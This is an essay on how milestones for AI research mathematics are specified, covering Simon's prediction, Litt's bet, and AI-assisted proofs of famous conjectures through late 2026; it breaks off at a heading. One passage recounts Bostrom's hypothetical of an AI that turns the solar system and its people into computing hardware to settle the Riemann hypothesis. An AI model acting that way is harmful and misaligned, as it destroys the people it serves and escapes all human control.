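# Proposed milestones for AI in research mathematics

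## What a milestone for AI mathematics has to specify

Research mathematics is work on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Since the 1950s, computer scientists, mathematicians and forecasters have proposed milestones, meaning achievements that would show a machine doing this work. Examples include proving an important theorem and writing a paper that a leading journal would print. AI systems reached several milestones between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, some much earlier than most mathematicians had expected. People still disagree about what a few of those results show, often because whoever set the milestone didn't fully specify it.

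### Conjectures, proofs and the people who check them

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement. Once proved, a conjecture becomes a theorem. Examples alone don't prove a conjecture, however many there are. Colton's survey *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, from about 2002, describes a conjecture he made about a family of whole numbers. A computer search up to one million found no exceptions. After trying and failing to prove the conjecture, he searched further and found a counterexample at 36,360,900.

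Mathematicians mostly learn whether a proof is right from other mathematicians. A journal sends a new paper to referees, specialists who look for errors and advise the editor on whether the result deserves publication. Refereeing is slow and sometimes misses errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Colton recounts that the proof stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a gap, which Wiles repaired.

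Lean automates part of this work. People or AI systems write a proof in this programming language, and a computer checks every step. Rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language is called formalization. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that formalization gets easier with use, because each group can build on the definitions and intermediate results that earlier groups added to a shared library.

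Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original conjecture. This match is known as statement fidelity. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can override the standard definition of the natural numbers and then "prove" a different statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The maintainers of Lean's mathematics library have written and checked official statements of several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. For any other conjecture, a Lean expert has to confirm the match. Lean also does not measure whether a theorem is important, so a trivial theorem can pass.

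For these reasons, Emily Riehl calls for both kinds of checking in *Testing Artificial Mathematical Intelligence*. She proposes that mathematicians accept a machine's text as a proof only if it comes in ordinary language with a full formalization, the software has verified the formalization, and expert referees have vetted both.

Two more terms apply to AI. Contamination means that the answer, or most of it, was in the AI's training data or in material it could look up. Autonomy is the share of the work, from choosing the question to writing the proof, that the AI does without human mathematical input.

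### Why olympiad gold did not settle the matter

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six perfectly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a score of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and olympiad coordinators graded the answers by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result, but according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), it had not entered the competition. It ran its model on the problems itself and published its result before Google did.

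This was impressive, but it was evidence about contest problems. Contest organizers already know the answers, and they pick problems that a gifted teenager can solve in the time allowed. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the conditions that OpenAI said it had copied from the human contest, which were two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet. That is an hour and a half per problem. In remarks that Willison (2025) reposted, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, compared that figure with the months or years that good research takes. He guessed that autonomous research faces much the same obstacles that keep AI from doing many other jobs, including long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards.

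Litt also asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." The proof arrived sixteen months later. He had allowed that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome, so his answer was more reasonable than it now looks, and his point about the olympiad still holds. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats that summer as the tipping point, mainly because the scores persuaded mathematicians to try the models on their own open questions. Mathematicians had to do this to find out what the models could do on such questions.

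### An early milestone and the theorem that may have met it

In a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem." He had written the talk with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of artificial intelligence, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It made three other predictions for the same period, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four in full.

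Newell and Simon had some grounds for confidence. With J. C. Shaw, they had built the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. One of its proofs was more elegant than the book's, but all 52 theorems were already known.

The result that people usually hold up against the prediction came in 1996. Its subject is Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to pin this algebra down. The first two say that the order and the grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

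$$n(n(x)+y)+n(n(x)+n(y))=x,$$

where one can read $+$ as "or" and $n$ as "not". Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could take the place of the third:

$$n(n(x+y)+n(x+n(y)))=x.$$

Robbins's equation holds in ordinary logic, because its left side amounts to "(x or y) and (x or not-y)", which is true exactly when x is. The hard question is whether every system that obeys the first two equations and Robbins's must be Boolean. Robbins and Huntington could not prove that it must, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem.

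*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune 1996) describes how the problem was solved. Around 1980, Steven Winker looked for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. He proved by hand, with insight from searches by theorem-proving programs, that it would be enough to find two elements $C$ and $D$ with $n(C+D)=n(C)$ in every Robbins algebra. William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, then gave the remaining step to EQP, a program that derives consequences from equations. The input was Robbins's equation and the assumption that no such pair exists. On 10 October 1996, after about eight days on a single processor, EQP reached a contradiction, which proved the conjecture. McCune then had a second program, Otter, rebuild the proof in full detail and a small separate program check it.

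Two historians of the field disagreed about whether this proof fulfilled the prediction. Colton concluded that no computer had yet both discovered and proved an important theorem. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, wrote that "Simon's prediction came true" in December 1996, when the proof reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Their disagreement is easier to understand if we divide the milestone into six parts: the task, the permitted human help, the bar for significance, the judge, the budget and the deadline.

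### The six parts

The task is what the machine has to produce, and its exact wording matters. Simon and Newell predicted that a machine would "discover and prove" an important theorem. EQP proved a statement that a person had proposed some sixty years earlier, so it did not discover what it proved. Colton cites the reverse case, a program called Graffiti that produced conjectures in graph theory for mathematicians to prove or refute. Beeson restates the prediction as one about proving new theorems, which drops both "discover" and "important". The word "new" also belongs to the task, since it excludes answers that are already in print. The Robbins proof meets this condition unusually clearly, because EQP worked from a couple of equations and had no library of earlier mathematics to copy from.

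Simon and Newell did not mention human help. Colton thought they had assumed a computer acting alone, and that this was perhaps the main reason their prediction had failed. Winker's reduction was a large contribution to the Robbins proof, and McCune chose the search settings. Beeson accepts that much help, but not the amount in the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, where mathematicians had reduced the problem to 1,476 cases and the computer only checked them. He also mentions a less clear case from 1966, within the prediction's ten years. Someone steering an interactive prover called SAM towards a known theorem noticed that an equation it had derived led directly to the answer to an open question. The prediction does not specify whether a result counts if a person had to notice its significance.

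"Important" is hard to define too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* pointed out that the theorem had a few theoretical applications, to do with the size of axiom systems, and no practical ones that the laboratory knew of. A problem that Tarski failed to solve can still matter to rather few people. The Fredkin Foundation set more specific criteria in the 1980s for its Leibniz Prize, which was for a "substantial" theorem in which a computer had played a major role. The American Mathematical Society's (AMS) *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* preserves the criteria. The paper had to be a natural candidate for one of the better journals and also for an established AMS prize, or even a Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics. The computer's contribution had to be more than auxiliary; new techniques or original definitions,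 for example, would qualify. The Robbins proof was hard to find, but it probably would not have met these criteria.

A milestone has to specify who will judge whether it has been met. *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* (Amarel, 1984) lists the experts who were to write the rules for the foundation's competition, including well-known mathematicians such as Paul Halmos and Daniel Gorenstein. The foundation later asked the AMS to appoint a committee. The 1957 prediction named no judge, so anyone could rule on it, including its author. In a 1998 email exchange, Simon told a philosopher who had asked for a citation that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Riehl's tests avoid this problem by naming a judge for each one. For instance, proof-checking software, the maintainers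 of the formal library, and a journal's referees and editors would judge a machine's original proof.

A budget limits the time, computing power, money and number of attempts. People forget this part most often, and Simon and Newell set no budget. McCune's eight days cover only "the successful search", not any searches that failed before it. That omission hardly matters for a single problem with a sixty-year history, but it matters a great deal once a system can try thousands of problems and its owner can publish only the solutions. In the spring of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's results up to then to Quanta Magazine as scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures".

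The deadline is the only part of the milestone that Simon's prediction specified properly. The ten years from his speech ended in November 1967, and EQP finished almost twenty-nine years later. Beeson notes the delay and forgives it, but anyone grading Simon as a forecaster should count it against him, because a prediction of this kind can never turn out false without a deadline. An open-ended milestone can also lapse without being met, as the Leibniz Prize shows. The AMS lists winners for the foundation's two lesser prizes but none for this one, and no further awards are planned because the funding is gone.

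The prediction therefore failed as a forecast. Setting the date aside, Colton and Beeson both accept that EQP proved a new theorem, and Colton even calls it important. They reach different verdicts because they disagree about whether a person may supply the conjecture, and the question stays open because the prediction has no rule on human help. Colton's reading fits the wording better, since "discover and prove" most naturally describes two achievements and EQP managed only one. A defender of Simon could reply that finding a proof is itself a discovery, and nothing in the 1958 text rules out that reading.

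### AI results in mathematics, July 2025 to November 2026

Quanta Magazine covers the results up to February 2026, and Lean's news page covers the one in April. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) covers those from May to November.

- July 2025: models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal level on the olympiad problems.
- October 2025: Ernest Ryu, working with ChatGPT, proves that an optimization method from 1983 converges.
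- November 2025: a paper reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems.
- 3 January 2026: five mathematicians report an unexpected structure in permutation groups, which they found through AlphaEvolve's code.
- 12 January 2026: Ravi Vakil and colleagues post a proof in algebraic geometry that they developed with Gemini-based systems.
- February 2026: AI models solve more than half of the ten research questions in the First Proof challenge.
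- April 2026: OpenAI uses ChatGPT 5.5 to find a Lean-verified proof about off-diagonal Ramsey numbers.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces that its model has resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture.
- September 2026: OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.
- October 2026: OpenAI releases some 700 results at once.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, releases a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
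- Also in 2026: AI refutes the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, as reported by Губайловский, in *В 2026 году тысячелетняя математика изменилась навсегда, и ее изменил ИИ*.

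## A paper good enough for a top journal

In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would not be writing papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. The milestone they agreed on has all six parts. Litt conceded in August 2026, although by his own account no AI had yet done what the bet required.

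### The terms of the bet

Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* traces the bet to 9 March 2025, when Litt posted a thread mocking inflated claims about AI. Besiroglu proposed a wager in the replies, and the two worked out terms in public. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750. Litt wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, but that it was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own.

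Besiroglu (2025) gives the fullest version of the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a market he opened on Manifold, where people trade predictions with play money. In March 2030, the best AI models would have to be able to write papers in number theory, the study of whole numbers, as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025. The AI would have to work autonomously, without detailed guidance on the mathematics, and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt would be the judge. Besiroglu later clarified that the AI had to do new research, not just produce text that looked like research.

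In the comments, Litt said he understood the bet to be about a capability, so the AI would have to succeed repeatedly, though one extraordinary achievement, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would also be enough. He described the budget as a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. He wasn't sure how to settle the bet if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, but he said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win in unclear cases.

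Litt has since described the bet in slightly different ways in his February 2026 essay, which Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes, and in his August interview with Be Giant.

| | Manifold market, 2025 | Litt's essay, February 2026 | Litt's interview, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Number theory | Any | Number theory |
| Quality | *Annals* papers of 2025 | The best few papers of 2025 | *Annals* papers of 2025 |
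| Cost per paper | $100,000 of computing | Comparable to human experts | No figure |
| Deadline | March 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |

The essay, read literally, sets a much higher bar for quality. A trader on the market put the output of the *Annals* at around 40 papers a year, and most of those can't be among the best few of 2025. Be Giant's summary is looser than any column of the table, because it mentions only one paper good enough for the *Annals*. One outstanding paper would satisfy that summary without showing the repeatable capability that Litt had in mind.

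The stakes give a rough idea of how unlikely Litt thought this was. If *p* is the probability that Besiroglu wins, then Litt's average gain in dollars is

$$250(1-p)-750p=250-1000p,$$

which is positive only when *p* is below 25%. For Besiroglu the bet made financial sense only above 25%. (Neither of them was doing this mainly for the money, so the figure is a loose guide to what they believed.)

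### The market and Litt's change of mind

Traders were less skeptical than Litt. The price on Besiroglu's market implied a 63% chance in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026. At 63%, someone on Litt's side of the bet would lose $380 on average. The price is a noisy estimate of whether AI will be capable of this, because it also depends on the chance that Litt will say so.

In the comments, one trader put the chance in single digits because the models he had tried made serious errors on nonstandard questions. Another calculated that at $100,000 per paper, $4 million would reproduce a year's output of the *Annals*, and $400 million would buy a hundred times that, which he guessed was worth more than a year of all human mathematics. He concluded that a win for Besiroglu would basically mean runaway AI progress was underway. He assumed that a system able to write some *Annals*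 papers could write every other kind. Two traders described a narrower route. One pointed out that disproving a conjecture can be enough for an *Annals* paper, and the other suggested that an AI might find a construction that people considered impossible and then write up the implications.

Litt moved towards the market early in 2026. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, he still estimated that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as easy or medium-difficulty olympiad problems. He said the models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, and that they could not do any task that takes a person six months. Yet in his February essay he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet, and that he had underestimated existing models, let alone future ones.

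### The unit distance conjecture

The first AI result that experts openly compared with an *Annals* paper came three months later, and it took the narrower route. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, including Litt (2026), simplified the proof and gave their individual opinions of it.

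The problem dates from 1946. Given $n$ points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Evenly spaced points on a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. If one grid point is $a$ steps across and $b$ steps up from another, the squared distance between them is $a^2+b^2$. The number 5 is a sum of two squares in 8 ways, counting order and signs. For $65=5\times13$ there are 16 ways, and for $1105=5\times13\times17$ there are 32. So a point deep inside a large grid has 32 others at distance $\sqrt{1105}$, and shrinking the whole grid by that factor turns all of those distances into 1. Every further prime of the right kind (those that leave remainder 1 on division by 4) doubles the count. But the primes keep getting larger, so the grid has to grow as well. The best trade-off gives

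$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, for some constant $C$. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In other words, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, the count eventually stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$. The best proven ceiling, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

The problem was famous among combinatorialists. Noga Alon believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and later raised this to $500 for a proof or disproof. In April 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks Erdős's problems, put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems. He wrote the list partly to correct people who had decided, after AI solved several much easier ones, that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI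 to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

The disproof starts from Erdős's grid. Its points are the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. They belong to a number field, a system that extends the fractions with the roots of a polynomial. The field's degree measures the size of this extension, and here it is 2. OpenAI's model generalized Erdős's construction by fixing the primes and letting the degree of the field grow. The more natural generalization is to pick another field and use more and more primes, as Erdős did. Will Sawin explains in the companion paper that this looks hopeless because the calculation gives Erdős's bound again for any fixed field, so the choice of field doesn't seem to matter.

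In the companion paper's version, the argument has four steps:

1. Take a sequence of fields of growing degree $2f$ in which one fixed prime, such as 101, splits into $f$ pairs of factors. Each pair offers an independent choice, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with $f$.
2. Turn these combinations into numbers of absolute value 1. Two combinations yield such a number only if they fall into the same class, and the number of classes grows too. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 supplies fields in which it grows slowly enough.
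3. Lay out the (suitably scaled) integers of the field in $f$ copies of the plane at once, and keep those within a radius $R$ in every copy. In fields of this type, a number with absolute value 1 in one copy has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding it therefore moves a point by exactly one unit in every copy, and any point within radius $R-1$ stays inside the window.
4. Discard all the copies except one. This leaves a set of points in an ordinary plane, with a great many pairs one unit apart.

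To see why this beats Erdős's bound, let $n$ be the number of points and $\nu$ the number of pairs at unit distance. The construction gives constants $A$ and $B$, with $B$ larger than $A$, such that $n\le A^f$ and $2\nu\ge B^f$. Eliminating $f$ gives

$$\nu\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,n^{\log B/\log A}.$$

The exponent is now a fixed number above 1, however large $n$ gets, which Erdős thought impossible. Any fixed excess over 1 refutes the conjecture, even the companion paper's, which is about $6\times10^{-38}$. A refinement by Sawin raises it to 0.014.

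People had come fairly close. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of number fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had considered increasing the degree but found the prospect "very scary", because intuition is hard to keep there and the approach often fails.

The model had very little human help. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics, that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the answer. Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot". People then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So people helped with the mathematics only by choosing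 the list of problems, although OpenAI may have tried many problems for each one the model solved.

Lean confirmed most of the proof within weeks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formalization of 14,831 lines that assumes only two earlier theorems without proof, one of them Golod and Shafarevich's. An independent formalization of roughly 33,000 lines assumes the same two. Confirming that a paper of this kind is correct therefore no longer has to wait for referees, though whether the result is good enough for a top journal is still a matter of judgment.

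### How good was it?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote in the companion paper that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals* and he had been asked for a quick opinion. He thought no earlier AI proof had come close. Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. This is strong evidence, although Gowers said he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail. Also, OpenAI solicited the companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, whereas a journal's editor would have picked the referees.

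The nine also had reservations, though. Bloom was less impressed once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalizes Erdős's own construction. He gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it improves our understanding of discrete geometry. The result shows that number theory has more to contribute there than people suspected, but it brings no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one, but she grants that nobody had any particular reason to do so. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

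Some of this is hindsight. Tsimerman warns that it's always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Litt told Epoch AI that looking at the proof afterwards is often the best way to judge difficulty, but that this tempts people to raise the standard whenever a model succeeds.

Gowers suggests making the question more precise by measuring the difficulty of a proof as the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could cheat by trying every possible series, so Gowers and his colleagues in Cambridge adjust the measure to something like $2^k+t$, where $k$ is the length of the hints in bits, $2^k$ is the number of possible series of that length, and $t$ is the time the expert then needs. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second would be to generalize the best known construction. Sawin supplied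 a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The expert might need more hints than these, but Gowers suspects their total length is fairly short.

Gowers compares this with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 *Annals* paper on a related problem of Erdős's, about how many different distances $n$ points must determine. He guesses that finding their proof would take a good many more hints, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. If Gowers is right, two papers can both deserve a place in the *Annals* even though one was much harder to find than the other, and an AI might be able to produce only the easier kind. He did not expect that limit to last, and bet in May that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would struggle to explain away as easier than they had looked.

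### Why Litt conceded

The unit distance result did not settle the bet, because it was a single paper and its subject was geometry, though it used tools from number theory. Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, but he didn't concede until early August, after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported progress on ten more long-standing problems. Even then he told Be Giant that "it still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon."

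Litt's concession was therefore a forecast, not a ruling that any AI system had met the terms. The forecast is credible because he was the judge and could have kept his money until 2030. But he never had to apply the terms to an actual set of papers, which would have required some awkward decisions, especially about the range of papers an AI had to be able to write. Litt told Be Giant he had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and that this was "definitely not true". The trader's $400 million calculation relied on the same assumption. Litt said the models' best work was "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

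Litt also explained why he had expected slower progress. By early 2025 the models knew so much that a person with the same knowledge would almost certainly have been doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so he inferred that they lacked some other abilities. They acquired some of those sooner than he expected. Others turned out to be unnecessary, because the models' advantages over humans, such as breadth of knowledge, are large enough to make up for the skills they still lack. The unit distance proof fits this account well. Bloom lists what a human would have needed: a willingness to spend a long time trying to disprove something that Erdős believed, the conviction that other number fields were worth exploring, and enough class field theory to complete the proof. Few geometers have all of these, and a model that has wide knowledge and can keep trying for a long time doesn't need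 a brilliant new idea.

The budget was less of a problem than the range. Willison (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that each of its ten August results cost under $2,000, but notes that the company didn't say how many other problems it spent that much on and failed to solve. The bet's $100,000 would pay for fifty attempts at $2,000 each. If the limit applies to the average cost per successful paper, as one reply under the market suggests, a model could fail 49 times out of 50 and stay within budget.

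Litt's "very soon" held up well. In October, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the way mathematicians expect prime numbers to behave, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* calls the proof a landmark result in number theory and quotes Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent years trying to find such a zero. The same release contained an even stronger theorem, a weakened form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. These results answer the objection about subject matter, and it would be hard to argue that they fall below the level of an ordinary *Annals* paper. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified it. In 2025, Litt had named this theorem as the kind of single achievement that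 would be enough, but he specified an autonomous proof, and Alpöge is a mathematician who worked on it with Claude.

### Has a top journal accepted one?

The *Annals* had not accepted any AI-generated paper when Litt conceded, and no such acceptance there or at a journal of similar rank seems to have become public by early December 2026. The nearest case comes from the company Axiom Math, which told Axios in May that five leading journals had accepted articles containing proofs by its system, AxiomProver. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) does not name the journals. The system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof. According to Axiom's founding mathematician, Ken Ono, in some cases it was given an open problem and found a complete proof by itself in about 24 hours. Human mathematicians then write the article around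 the result, so the referees were still judging papers written by people.

An AI can't publish under its own name in the *Annals of Mathematics*, whose *Submission Guidelines* require authors to be human and to take full responsibility for the paper, including its correctness and citations. The journal allows AI to contribute ideas and even proofs, as long as the authors declare this and identify where these contributions appear in the paper. Other publishers also exclude AI authors. The AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts a 2023 statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which argues that AI tools cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar reason.

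The original unit distance paper would therefore have been ineligible, because its only named author is OpenAI. It might also have broken the rule on citations, since Wood complained that it did not properly reference closely related ideas in the literature, some of which the companion paper traces. Gowers was judging the mathematics, and somebody would have had to fix the paper and sign it before the *Annals* could act on his advice. Requiring a human signature also makes publication a poor test of autonomy, because every accepted paper will have human authors, whether they did most of the work or almost none. Readers will be able to tell which only from the declaration of AI use.

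Acceptance is also slow, and AI is making the queue longer. Litt told Epoch AI that mathematics already had a refereeing crisis, with far more papers than anyone could check carefully. Over two months of 2025, he had counted 12 or 13 new papers on the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. All but one were nonsense, most of it apparently written by language models, and the better the writing, the longer it took him to find the error. Some mathematicians would give up on the system altogether. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, says that we don't, and that French colleagues were complaining about academic publishing long before AI. Informal checking can be much faster when a result is exciting and the proof is short. Victor Wang, another of the nine, suspects that people would have been less willing to check the unit distance proof if the simplified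 version had been longer than a few pages.

A milestone that requires actual acceptance would thus lag well behind the models' abilities. Only six months separated the unit distance result from the Riemann hypothesis, and referees can easily take longer than that to review a difficult paper. Litt and Besiroglu avoided the delay by asking whether a paper was as good as those in the *Annals*, whether or not anyone submitted it. They also fixed the comparison at 2025. This was sensible because the *Annals* will probably raise its standards if AI makes strong results common, and it might reject an AI paper in 2030 that it would have accepted in 2025.

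This approach reduces quality to one person's opinion, and in this case that person had $750 at stake. A panel of independent number theorists would have been a better judge. To test the AI's range, the panel would also need papers from many parts of number theory, including those the AI attempted and could not finish.

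## The proof of a famous conjecture

A famous conjecture seems to avoid the need for a judge like Litt. Mathematicians fixed the statement long before any AI could attempt it, and many experts have failed to prove it, which is good evidence that it is hard. Success is easy to recognize, since a correct proof settles the question whatever anyone thinks of its style. Contamination is also less of a worry, because specialists would almost certainly know if someone had already published a solution.

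In March 2026 Terence Tao argued that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, because a proof seems to need new mathematics. If it does, an AI that proved the hypothesis would have to do more than apply known methods.

Writers on AI risk gave the Riemann hypothesis a different role. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to settle it, and which turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. To illustrate the danger of badly chosen goals, he needed a harmless-sounding task so hard that more computing power would always help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, calls the hypothesis, in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, the one mathematical result that people had named, over three decades, as the "coal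 mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

### The problems that fell in the second half of 2026

In July AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps that take in a list of complex numbers and use polynomials to produce another list of the same length. One example is

$$(x,\,y)\mapsto(x,\;y+x^2).$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. For the map $(x,y)\mapsto(x,\,y+x^2)$, it equals 1 everywhere, and the map has a polynomial inverse, $(x,y)\mapsto(x,\,y-x^2)$. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has such an inverse. A counterexample has a nonzero constant determinant but sends two different points to the same point. Anyone can check an explicit counterexample with routine algebra, though finding one may take clever searching more than new theory.

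OpenAI's ten results followed in early August and led Litt to concede. That month, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made significant progress on a question about the distribution of the primes. Scientific American cautioned that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity $u$ and the pressure $p$ of an incompressible fluid, such as water, change over time:

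$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $\nu$ is the fluid's viscosity and $f$ is an outside force, such as stirring. The question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its velocity can become infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The answer has little practical importance. As Tao (2026) explained a few days before the announcement, people who simulate fluids already understand what their methods can and can't do, and a proof would not radically change weather forecasting.

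A solver can win the prize by proving any one of the four statements in the official problem description. Two say that flows with no outside force always stay smooth, and the other two say that some flow breaks down under a smooth force. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that OpenAI proved a blowup with forcing. This meets the official terms, but the solver has a lot of freedom in designing both the force and the starting flow.

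Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, released forced blowups for several related equations at about the same time. Tao (2026) described their method. They start with a smooth flow and add a small ripple that varies much faster. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and the ripple then amplifies a still finer one. The fine ripples barely disturb the coarse ones, so the process can continue until blowup.

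On 20 November the same two mathematicians, again relying heavily on AI, announced a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the strategy, which is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. So an AI had met the milestone "solve the Navier–Stokes problem" in September, but the version that most people would picture, in which no force acts on the fluid, stayed open for another ten weeks.

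In October OpenAI proved half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Yang–Mills theory describes the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Solving the problem requires proving that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time), and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest possible particle weighs more than zero. OpenAI proved the first part, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The mass gap was still unproven late that month.

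Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with Lean versions. The statement compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products, some with plus signs and some with minus signs, and the permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. For a table with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$,

$$\det=ad-bc,\qquad \operatorname{per}=ad+bc.$$

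An $n\times n$ table gives $n!$ products, which is more than three million for $n=10$. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in roughly $n^3$ operations. VP ≠ VNP is the conjecture that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. Computer scientists had wanted a proof since the late 1970s because the conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the unproved claim that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

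### What the Riemann hypothesis says

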